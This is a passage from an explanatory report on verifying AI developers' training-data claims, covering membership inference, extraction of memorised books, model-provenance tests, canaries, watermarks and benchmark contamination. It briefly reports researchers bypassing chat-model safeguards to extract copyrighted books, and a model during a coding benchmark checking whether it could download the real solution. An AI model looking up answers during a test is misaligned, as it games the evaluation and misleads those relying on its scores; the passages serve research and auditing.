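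| Ilić and colleagues | GPT-2, all weights fine-tuned on news | 82.6% | 4.2% |
| Ilić and colleagues | GPT-2, LoRA fine-tuning on news | 1.5% | 19.9% |

A clean result from a test that an outsider could realistically run does almost nothing to rule out that a developer used a document once in pretraining. The tests work much better on documents that were repeated or used in full fine-tuning, but the verifier would have to know that one of those conditions applied. Most developers also remove duplicates from their data, which removes many of the cases that the tests could catch.

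### Pooling many texts

A publisher usually wants to know about a whole catalogue, and weak evidence from many texts can add up to strong evidence. In the OLMo experiment, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85% of the pairs. Dataset inference combines evidence across texts by testing whether the suspect texts have a different average score from similar texts that the developer cannot have used.

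The average difference between paired documents was 0.71 standard deviations, so the signal from n pairs is 0.71 × √n standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs a signal of about 2.49 standard errors for 80% power, so 13 pairs are enough. The test needs 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with only the published checkpoint from before the experiment. If such a test found nothing, a 20% probability that the developer used the collection would fall to about 5%.

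That figure applies only if the developer used every document in the collection. If it used one in ten, the average difference would shrink to about a tenth, and the test would need roughly a hundred times as many pairs. A publisher with a large archive might have that many, but a novelist would not.

A poor match between the two collections is more dangerous, because adding texts increases the statistical confidence in a wrong answer. The inserted documents were mostly scientific papers from arXiv, and training on them also raised the probability of other arXiv papers that the model never saw. This raised log-probability by 0.0421 per token, more than the 0.0232 effect of inserting a paper itself. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused arXiv papers with unused posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than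 99.9% of trials.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini et al., 2024) suggests that authors could use their unpublished drafts as the comparison collection. Zhang and colleagues reply that a final version differs from its drafts in quality and structure, and that the effects of publication still apply. Choosing the comparison collection at random before publication would make the collections comparable. Canaries, the randomly chosen strings that owners can plant in their data, rely on the same idea.

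### Extracting long passages

A verifier can avoid most of these statistical problems by getting the model to reproduce a long passage. Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound evidence because a long match is very unlikely to be a coincidence when so many other continuations are possible. The passage must be distinctive, and the prompt must not reveal it. Researchers conventionally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

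Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens. They repeated this every ten characters through the whole book. A passage counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. This is a demanding standard, because even if a model gave every token a 90% probability, the passage would have a probability of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

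Cooper and colleagues found very few false positives when they tested the method on books published after the models were trained, and on Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. The method extracted only copyright notices and widely repeated material, such as famous speeches and Bible verses. The models probably learned these passages from other copies on the web, so extraction can prove that a model learned a passage but not which file it came from.

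Failing to extract a book is much weaker evidence than succeeding. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost completely. Meta had trained it on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that includes both. Books3 also contains *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, yet no model that Cooper and colleagues tested yielded even 0.4% of it. For most of the 200 books, the Llama model yielded less than 2%. If Meta had denied using *Sandman Slim*, a verifier relying on extraction might well have believed the denial.

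Commercial chat services add refusals and filters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four services in August and September 2025, supplying only a short opening from each book. Counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. They recovered nothing from a novel published after the models' training cutoffs.

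The low figure for GPT-4.1 does not show that it had memorised less, because it refused to continue after the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that it sometimes complied with a request it had refused earlier. A verifier who stops at a refusal has tested the model's safeguards, not how much it memorised. Results also varied with the settings, so a report of failed extraction should state the number of attempts and the settings used.

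Fine-tuning a chat model can bring out memorised text that ordinary prompts do not. A 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books this way. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts that the technique can work but rejects that figure. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* counted matches as short as five words, pooled them from 100 attempts at each excerpt, and used prompts that contained detailed summaries of the passages. Cooper objects that a capable model could produce many such matches from the summary alone. The original paper did not run the whole procedure on books the models could not have seen, so nobody knows how much of the 85–90% is coincidence.

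The dispute matters outside research because people involved in or considering lawsuits had asked Cooper about citing the paper. Some of the paper's evidence holds up despite the criticism. The longest continuous passage in that evidence was about 460 words, which neither chance nor a summary could plausibly explain.

Running both extraction and membership inference tests is worthwhile, because membership inference can flag training texts that are impractical to extract. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA, a membership inference test, scored as most likely to be in one small model's training data. Of these, 713 were in the data, but even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A text that the developer used only once may well escape both tests.

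### Was one model built from another?

Developers also claim to have trained a model from scratch, without starting from another company's weights. If the claim is false, the declared compute and data omit what was used to train the original model. A verifier testing this claim can calculate the false positive rate exactly, because the tests use random choices that the developers made during training.

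Training begins with random weights, and the units in a layer have no natural order, so a model with its units shuffled was just as likely to arise as the real one. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) uses this fact to test whether two models had separate random starts. The verifier measures how closely the weights of model A match those of model B, then shuffles A's units many times and measures again. If the two models started separately, the real A should match B about as well as its shuffled copies do. If it matches B better than all of 999 shuffled copies do, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000, whatever data the developers used. In a trial on 21 open models, the tests identified every related pair.

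For this test, the verifier needs the weights of both models. A developer could defeat it by shuffling the units of a copied model, which does not change the model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test that first pairs up units that respond alike. It withstands this kind of disguise but does not give an exact false positive rate. Neither test is meant to detect distillation, because a student model can start from its own random weights.

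*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) presents a test of whether a suspect model descends from an original model. The test needs only token probabilities from the suspect model and the order in which the original developer used its training data. Models tend to remember later data better, so a descendant should give somewhat higher probabilities to texts from late in the original run. If the suspect model is not a descendant, any correlation with that order is due to chance, because the original developer shuffled the data. The test gave false alarm probabilities of around one in 100 million or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models.

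The power of this test depends on how the original developer trained its model. In the OLMo experiment, the developer steadily reduced the size of the weight adjustments, so early documents affected the model more at first than later ones did, but their effect also faded more. Banaei and colleagues found almost no difference between early and late documents by the end of training. The test might therefore miss a real descendant of a base model trained mostly in this way.

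## Plant markers in data before training

The tests for copied models get their exact false positive rates from random choices that developers made during training. The owner of a text can supply the randomness instead by adding a random string, called a canary, before publishing the text. Benchmark authors announce their canaries and ask developers to discard any file that contains one. A publisher that wants to find out whether a developer used its articles can hide a canary in them and later check whether the developer's model has learned it.

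### When a model recites a public canary

The best-known public canary is a long hexadecimal string in the task files of BIG-bench, a collection of test tasks for language models. It was added in 2022 so that developers could filter those files out of their training data. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, other benchmark authors later built their own canaries around the same string so that a filter for the original would also catch their files. More recently, *QuoteBench* (2026), a test of AI-written shell commands, included a canary in every task file.

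The BIG-bench canary string is too long to guess, so a model that recites it must have learned it in training. But identical copies also appear in blog posts and forum threads about AI evaluation. Recitation therefore refutes the claim "we removed every document that contained the canary" but not "we did not train on BIG-bench", because the model may have seen only a page that discusses the string.

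*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists five models that reproduce the canary string: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two from November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Google's Dave Orr confirmed that the company does not filter on canaries, which explains Gemini's case, and that it uses other methods to remove benchmark data. The post argues that these methods miss benchmarks nobody at Google thought to exclude and transcripts of models working through test problems. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google searches for the questions themselves, which should catch such transcripts with or without a canary. That answers the objection about transcripts but not the one about overlooked benchmarks, because a developer can only search for questions from tests it knows about.

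Claude Opus 4.5 is a more puzzling case. Anthropic says in the model's system card that it dropped documents containing the BIG-bench canary. It also admits that some test material stayed in the training data because the filters missed it when the formatting differed. This is a guess, but the filters might also have missed a page that split the canary across two lines.

Reproducing test content is better evidence that a model trained on a benchmark than reproducing the canary, because the model could have learned the canary from a page about canaries, which would not contain the test problems. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes a trial in which GPT-4-base also recalled large portions of code from several of 19 benchmark tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a base model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, that answered one problem from a coding test and then wrote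 out the next problems in their original order.

A verifier learns very little when a model fails to recite a public canary. The developer can delete the string and still train on the benchmark questions it marked, or train the model to refuse to recite it.

### A random draw gives a known error rate

Zhang and colleagues, who reject ordinary membership tests as proof, accept a test based on randomly drawn canaries:

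1. The owner makes a list of N strings of the same kind, such as random nine-digit article numbers.
2. The owner draws one at random, adds it to the text and publishes the text. The other strings stay unpublished.
3. Once the model is out, the verifier measures its loss on all N strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.
4. If the published string is among the k lowest, the verifier concludes that the model trained on it.

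The false positive rate has a simple limit:

false positive rate ≤ k / N

To see why, suppose the model never trained on the published string. Its weights are then independent of which string the owner drew. Some string on the list must have the lowest loss, and the chance that the owner drew that one is 1 in N. If N = 1,000 and the published string ranks first, the p-value (the probability of ranking that high by luck alone) is 0.001. This holds whatever model the training produced, so the verifier does not need to know the developer's data or retrain anything.

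An ordinary membership test lacks this guarantee because an outsider cannot know how the model would have turned out without the text. The only randomness in the rank test comes from the owner's draw. Some strings on the list may well be unusually easy for the model to predict, but the owner was no more likely to draw those than any others. When the list is too long to test in full, the verifier can compare the published string with a random sample of the rest.

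The guarantee has two conditions. The owner must draw the published string uniformly from a set of alternatives, rather than choose a favourite and add the alternatives afterwards. The published string must also not influence anything else in the training data. A character's name fails this second condition because reviewers and fans repeat it. A meaningless string in the hidden code of a web page will probably pass, since hardly anyone except a crawler will read it. The BIG-bench canary fails because many pages quote it, so a rank test would show that a model had trained on the string, but not on which page.

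A court would also want proof that the owner followed the steps. On the day of the draw, the owner can publish a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the contents of the list without revealing them. The owner should also state in advance how many canaries it will test. Someone who plants 50, each with its own list of 1,000, and reports only the best result has about a 5% chance of getting a first-place rank by luck.

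Even a sound positive result shows only that the model trained on some copy of the marked text. If another site republished the article with its hidden code intact, the developer may have copied it from there without visiting the publisher's site.

### How many copies a model needs

The rank test limits false alarms, but its power depends on whether the model learned the string. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues measured this in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) by planting markers in the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They called the markers traps, after the fictitious streets that mapmakers add to catch copyists. Each trap was a passage of synthetic text, inserted between 1 and 1,000 times at random places in one public-domain book. The model was trained on the books twice.

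The best test divided the model's loss on a trap by Llama 2 7B's loss on the same trap. Traps of 25 tokens were nearly undetectable even after 1,000 insertions, with an AUC of 0.557. Traps of 100 tokens reached an AUC of 0.639 after 100 insertions and 0.748 after 1,000. Among the 100-token traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable text to about 0.8 for the least predictable. Existing membership tests on books without traps did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524.

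A single trap with an AUC of 0.748 provides weak evidence. In a list of 1,000 strings, it would rank around 250th on average. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, a rank test with a 1% false positive rate would detect the trap only about 8% of the time, and a negative result would lower a 20% suspicion to 18.8%. Pooling helps, as it does for ordinary text. With 12 books, each containing its own trap, the power would be a little over 80%, and a negative result would lower the suspicion to about 4%. But 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap come to 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the experiment, so a novelist could hardly use them.

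A website has room for markers in many documents. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) add the same random string to many documents and compare the model's loss on it with its loss on other random strings. They report the difference in standard deviations. In small models trained on 100 million tokens, marking more documents strengthened the signal up to about 200 documents, but added little beyond that. Longer strings also helped, because averaging over more tokens reduces the noise. As the training data grew to 12 billion tokens, the signal faded in a model with 70 million parameters, but the loss on the planted string barely changed in one with 410 million.

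Wei and colleagues used markers that already existed to test a much larger model, BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Programmers often post file hashes, which are fixed-length fingerprints that look like random hexadecimal digits. The team looked up how often particular hashes appeared in BLOOM's training data and compared the model's loss on each with its loss on random digits.

| Study | Model | Marker | Copies | Result |
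|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeus and colleagues | 1.3 billion parameters, 3 trillion tokens | 50-token trap | 100 | AUC 0.521 |
| Meeus and colleagues | same | 50-token trap | 1,000 | AUC 0.627 |
| Meeus and colleagues | same | 100-token trap | 1,000 | AUC 0.748 |
| Wei and colleagues | 176 billion parameters, 341 billion tokens | Hashes of 32 to 128 digits | 90 or more | Reliable detection at a false positive rate below 5% |
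| Wei and colleagues | same | 128-digit hash | 12 | 10 standard deviations in the best case |

BLOOM learned its markers from far fewer copies than CroissantLLM needed, and its smaller training set does not explain this. Ninety copies in 341 billion tokens is about one in every 4 billion, while CroissantLLM's most frequent traps appeared about once in every 1.5 billion. The most likely reason is that BLOOM is roughly 135 times larger. It may also have helped that BLOOM's random digits are harder to predict than CroissantLLM's synthetic passages, and that its copies were less concentrated. Each CroissantLLM trap was repeated within a single book, so the model was trained on many copies at once. Wei and colleagues noticed a similar effect in BLOOM, where two long hashes with many copies gave weak signals because most of the copies were in the same document.

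The figure of 90 is a rough guide. It comes from hashes that happened to be in the data, and the shortest ones gave strong signals only above 100 copies.

### Watermarks that show up in a model's answers

Both methods require token probabilities. A verifier who can only read a model's answers needs a marker that affects ordinary writing. Some language models can add such a marker, called a text watermark, to their output. Before choosing each token, the program running the model feeds the previous few tokens and a secret key into a random number generator. The generator puts part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, on a "green list", and the program makes those tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

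Zhang and colleagues suggest that owners watermark their text in this way before publishing it. A model trained on enough of the text picks up a faint preference for the same tokens. The verifier collects N tokens of the model's answers and counts those on the green list. If the model never trained on the watermarked text, the count follows a binomial distribution:

green tokens ~ Binomial(N, 0.25)

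In 10,000 tokens, the verifier would expect 2,500 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 43. A count of 2,700 would be 4.6 standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance roughly twice in a million trials.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the trace survives. The researchers used the chat model Llama 2 7B to generate 100,000 watermarked questions and answers, then fine-tuned Llama 1 7B on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked examples. The trace appears only after word sequences that were in the second model's training data, so they prompted that model with questions like those the first had generated.

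The results depended on how much the verifier knew. A company that kept the answers it sold to a suspected rival can look for those exact word sequences. Otherwise, it has to use new watermarked text on similar subjects.

| Verifier has the original outputs | Access to the suspect model | Watermarked share of fine-tuning data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Token probabilities | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
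| Yes | Answers only | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| No | Token probabilities | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| No | Answers only | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

The tests that used only answers took about 10,000 queries.

These p-values are trustworthy only if the verifier counts each sequence of tokens once and ignores sequences already in the prompt. When Sander and colleagues skipped part of this procedure, the test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for a model that had never trained on watermarked text, because the model had copied watermarked phrases from the prompts. With the full procedure, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such a model.

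### "We did not train on a rival's outputs"

Watermarks offer a direct way to check a company's claim that it did not distil a competitor's model, provided the competitor watermarked its answers before the suspected copying began. Because the competitor holds the key and has an interest in the result, a neutral party should run the test with a key that the competitor committed to in advance.

A positive result does not prove deliberate distillation. People post AI-written text online, and a web crawl can pick it up. Contractors may also use a rival's chatbot to write examples that the developer paid humans to write. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) adds that someone can train a model to imitate another model's watermark, and could use it to produce text that appears to come from that other model. The logs help separate these cases. If the trace is much stronger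 for answers that the rival sold to the developer's account than for the rival's other watermarked text, accidental collection becomes hard to believe.

A clean result is some evidence against extensive copying. By the figures above, a text-only test would probably detect the copying if a tenth of the fine-tuning data came from the rival, but it could easily miss a much smaller share. All the evidence comes from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters that the team fine-tuned, mostly for several passes, so it is weak evidence about rival text in pretraining.

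Developers can also weaken the trace. In one trial, Sander and colleagues fine-tuned the second model again on human-written text, and the typical p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. That is still strong evidence, but *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* reports that models trained to write watermarked text lost that ability after they were fine-tuned on normal text. Using a form of LoRA raised the p-value from about 10⁻³² to 10⁻¹¹. The rival's choice of watermark matters even more. When the green list depended on the previous four tokens instead of one, the typical p-value in a text-only test rose from about 10⁻⁴⁴ to 0.04, even though all the fine-tuning data were watermarked.

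A developer could also have another model rephrase the rival's answers before training on them. If it uses the rival's model only to grade its own model's answers, the test would find nothing because there is no watermarked text to learn from, but many people would still call this distillation.

### How markers get lost

An owner has to plant a marker before the developer collects the data, so the method cannot help with anything already published without one. A marker in one collection cannot show whether the developer used another. Copies can also lose their markers. For example, if a company buys and scans a printed book, the scan will not contain code hidden in the web version.

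Removing duplicates from training data can also remove markers, since most rely on repetition. Meeus and colleagues argue that developers mostly remove duplicate documents, so a trap repeated across different articles would remain. Removing repeated passages would catch it, but they think this takes a lot of computation and sometimes harms the model. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting slightly different versions of one trap, so that a search for exact repeats would not find them all.

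Filters may also delete a marker and leave the text around it. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that Apache Nutch, a crawler of the kind used for Common Crawl, collected it. A developer that keeps only the visible text would still remove the trap. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing ordinary letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, a change readers cannot see. A developer can convert the lookalikes back, and the watermarks weakened one another when many owners used them. A developer that wants to hide its use of a text can strip out any marker it recognises, so a rank test may find nothing even though the developer trained on the text.

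### Measure the power in advance

It is better to measure power on the developer's own model, using control markers that the verifier knows were in the training data, than to estimate it from published experiments. An owner's estimate would be unreliable, given the gap between 1,000 weak copies in one model and 90 strong ones in another.

The verifier draws the controls at random in the same way as the real markers, and chooses how many copies of each to include. The developer agrees to train on them. After training, the verifier runs the rank test on every control. The share of controls that the test detects at each number of copies is its power for markers of that kind.

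*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses a similar design to study memorisation in fine-tuning. It places 14 canaries at each of five repetition levels, from 1 to 16, within a set of 10,000 training examples. It also trains the model with and without the more frequent canaries, keeping the others in the same positions, to test whether frequent canaries change how well the model learns rarer ones. A verifier needs to know this too, because controls that interfere with the real markers would give a misleading estimate.

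Fourteen controls per level is too few for a strong claim about power. If the verifier detects 59 out of 59 controls, it can say with 95% confidence that the power is at least 95%. With a 1% false positive rate, failing to detect the owner's marker would then lower a 20% suspicion to about 1.2%. These figures apply only to markers with the same length, number of copies and placement as the controls.

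The verifier must also choose the scoring method before looking at the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever method gives the verdict they want. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that still predicted nearly all of its 20 canaries well, so its average loss on them had hardly changed. But for three of them, it sometimes got the last one or two characters wrong. A test that required exact recitation would count those three as forgotten, while a test based on loss would count them as memorised.

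The controls need to go through the same collection and filtering as the owner's text. If the developer adds them to the finished dataset, they skip the filters that might remove a real marker, and the measured power will be too high. A regulator could instead publish controls on websites that the developer says it crawls, and later check the records to confirm that the developer collected those pages. The developer must not be able to tell which markers are controls, or it could keep those and delete the rest.

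## Check whether a model was trained on its tests

Planted controls help only if someone put them in the data before training, and most benchmarks have none, so a verifier usually has to work with the benchmark as published. The verifier is looking for contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in training data. Contamination can inflate a score because the model may recall answers it could not have worked out.

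A developer can truthfully deny contamination even when its scores are misleading. After Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, rumours spread that the company had trained them on test sets. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, publicly denied this. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had fudged the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. Both men could be right, since picking the best version for each test raises scores without any training on the questions. A verifier should also ask which exact model produced each score.

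### Search the training data for the questions

Developers usually check for contamination by looking for shared runs of words:

1. Convert the test questions and the training data to lower case and strip the punctuation.
2. List every run of, say, 13 consecutive words in each question.
3. Scan the training data for those runs.
4. Delete the matching documents, or report which questions matched.

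This search easily misses paraphrases. A 30-word question contains 18 runs of 13 words, and each includes the question's 13th or 26th word, so replacing those two words with synonyms leaves nothing to match. A translation shares no runs with the original. Searching for shorter runs catches more paraphrases, but it also flags stock phrases that appear in thousands of documents unrelated to the test.

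Searching by meaning can catch rephrased test questions that a word-overlap search misses. The LLM Decontaminator, a tool from 2023, finds the training passages most similar to each test question and asks a language model whether any of them is a rephrasing. In its creators' experiment, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on rephrased test questions scored about as well as GPT-4 on those tests, and a word-overlap search did not flag the data. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) points out that the tool needs access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have.

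In July 2026 an open model turned out to have been trained on rephrased questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. This could be discovered because the model's training data were public. If a closed model had been trained on the same questions, its developer could have reported that a word-overlap search found no matches, and no outsider could have contradicted it.

Test material can also enter training data as part of a larger collection. xAI disclosed that the training data for its Grok 4.5 model included a snapshot of the codebase of Cursor, a coding tool. That would contaminate any test built from that code, even if the test file itself was never in the data. Searching the data for the test's questions might miss this, because the answers would be in ordinary program files that do not contain the questions' wording.

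The verifier can measure how well a search detects paraphrased test questions by adding known paraphrases to a copy of the data and counting how many the search finds. This detection rate applies only to the datasets the developer declared.

### Does the model prefer the published order?

An outsider without the training data can sometimes use the order of a benchmark's questions to check whether a model was trained on them. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) relies on the fact that many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order. A model that trained on the benchmark file may have memorised that order and so assign it a higher probability than other orders, which there is no reason to expect from a model that never trained on the file.

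In the simplest version of the test, the verifier joins all the questions into one long text, X, and computes its log-probability. The verifier then shuffles the questions m times and computes the log-probability of each shuffled list:

p-value = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as X) / (m + 1)

If the original order beats all 999 shuffles, the p-value is 0.001, as in the shuffling test for copied models. This holds whatever else was in the training data.

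A whole benchmark is often too long for a model to process at once, and a very small p-value needs a great many shuffles. The more practical version cuts the list into r blocks of consecutive questions. For each block, the verifier takes the log-probability of the published order and subtracts the average over shuffles of the same block. Call this difference dᵢ. The test statistic is:

t = d̄ / (s / √r)

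Here d̄ is the average of the differences and s is their standard deviation. Suppose there are 20 blocks, with an average difference of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Then t is about 2.24, and a model that had never trained on the file would produce a t at least that high about 2% of the time.

The test worked on models as small as 1.4 billion parameters, with benchmarks of only 1,000 questions that appeared a few times in the training data. When Oren and colleagues audited four public models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

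*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, got a very different result with the same test. At a significance level of 0.001, it reported contamination in every 7-billion-parameter open model it examined except the base version of Google's Gemma. The flagged benchmarks included XQuAD, which asks several questions about each paragraph. If the published file keeps those questions together, any competent model will assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one, because each question helps predict the next. This could produce some of the positive results without any contamination. Before trusting a positive result, a verifier should confirm that the published order is random, or shuffle only in ways that keep related questions together.

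A clean result does not rule out training on the benchmark. The test detects memorised question order, so it would miss training on questions that the developer had shuffled, rephrased or stored as separate documents. Reinforcement learning on individual questions would probably not teach the model their order either. If the benchmark was assembled from public sources, the model may have learned the answers from those sources, which do not follow the benchmark's order. The verifier also needs token probabilities to run the test.

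### Ask the model what it remembers

SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of AI coding ability, has that problem. OpenAI published it in August 2024 with 500 tasks based on real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and passes if its own fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. The human fix, called the gold patch, has usually been public for years.

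*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports, as its first evidence of contamination, that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out. One of the 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved required a parameter called `edit_only`. In its chain of thought, the model recalled that Django, the project in question, had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

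OpenAI then automated the questioning. It gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and allowed it up to 15 turns to draw out any information another model had about the task. One judge model rated how much new detail each answer contained. A second checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and staff read the strongest examples.

All three target models recalled material from some tasks:

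| Model | What the published prompt supplied | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Task ID and part of the description | The repair, including a condition that the hint did not mention |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Task ID and the subject of the change | The file, the method, the four lines of code and the comment above them |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Task ID only | Details of the description, the repair and its line numbers |

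The Gemini example is the hardest to explain as a guess, because the prompt contained nothing about the fault. The GPT-5.2 example is weaker evidence, since a good programmer given the same hint might have written nearly the same repair.

These answers refute a claim that no test solutions were in the training data, but not a claim that the developer never used the benchmark file. Each task ID consists of a project's name and the number of a code change on GitHub, so a model trained on GitHub could connect the number with the repair without encountering SWE-bench. OpenAI notes that many developers train on these projects. To claim truthfully that no test solutions were in its training data, a developer would have to exclude the repairs and the discussions of them, as well as the file.

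OpenAI published one example per model. It did not report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence, or give results for comparable code changes made after the models were trained. Without this information, a reader cannot estimate how often the procedure raises a false alarm or how much of any score came from memory. As with books, a model's failure to recall a repair would be weak evidence that it was not trained on it.

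OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete gold patch. But a later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

### Compare old questions with new ones

If a model has memorised a test, it should do worse on new questions of the same difficulty. Outsiders can make this comparison without token probabilities or training data. It also measures whether the published score overstates the model's ability, which is what users of a benchmark care about most.

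In 2024, researchers at Scale AI tested whether models had been trained on GSM8K, a popular public test of school arithmetic. They had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K in difficulty and style. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggested that memorisation explained part of the difference.

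Writing matched questions is expensive, and once they are published, models may be trained on them too. MathArena, launched in 2025, instead tests models on mathematics competition problems soon after the organisers release them. MathArena found strong signs of contamination in results on AIME 2024, a competition for US school students, although the best models also did well on later contests. Competitions supply new questions every year, but their difficulty varies, so a lower score on a newer contest may only mean that it was harder.

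The comparison is good at detecting heavy contamination and poor at detecting a little. Suppose a verifier has 500 public questions and 500 new ones of equal difficulty. The model gets 80% of unfamiliar questions right and 100% of those it trained on. With a 1% false positive rate and a prior suspicion of 20%, the results are roughly:

| Share of public questions in training data | Expected gap | Power | Suspicion after a clean result |
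|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 6% | 19.1% |
| 25% | 5 points | 40% | 13.2% |
| 50% | 10 points | 98% | 0.4% |

The figures hold only if training on a question guarantees a correct answer. If it helps only sometimes, the comparison has less statistical power. Contamination can barely raise the score of a model that already gets 98% of unfamiliar questions right, so the comparison could not detect contamination in such a model at any realistic sample size.

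### Innocent reasons for a gap

A gap can also come from practice on similar puzzles. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The previous record was 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this jump with results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved much less over Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 on Witness, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

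Ning thought the pattern was consistent with training on data specific to this type of game. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles without using any from the test itself. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one weak result might be an isolated regression and that the scores were compatible with broader gains in reasoning. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. None of this evidence contradicts a claim that Anthropic did not train on the test.

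Testing conditions can change scores more than contamination would. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the testing software let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. The way refusals are scored also matters. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI measured Claude Fable 5 at 93.18% on the hardest GPQA questions when an older model answered those that Fable 5 refused, and at 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. If a verifier ran the old questions under one rule and the new questions under the other, the gap would look like severe contamination.

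A model with internet access may look up the answer. During a run of Senior SWE-Bench, a coding test that allows such access, Claude Fable 5 recognised that a task resembled a change in a public project and checked whether it could download the real code. Snorkel AI's *Adapting Senior SWE-Bench for more benchmark-aware models* (2026) reports signs of cheating in under 1% of the trials in its initial results, and describes further restrictions that Snorkel AI added after Fable 5 appeared. Looking up answers inflates the score on old tasks but not on new ones, even if the model was never trained on the tests, and the lookups will appear in the log of the test run.

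Before treating a gap between scores on the old and new questions as evidence of contamination, a verifier should run both sets with the same settings, treat refusals the same way and turn off web access. It also helps to include several models that predate the old test. If they show the same gap, the new questions are harder.

### Keep the test private

A developer can't train on questions it has never had, so a score on a private test is better evidence of ability than a score on a public one. But a private test doesn't help show whether the developer trained on a public benchmark unless the two tests are matched closely enough to compare.

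How private a test is also depends on who paid for it. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems whose answers were not public. The public then learned that OpenAI had funded the work. Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, said in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions. An Epoch director said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them.

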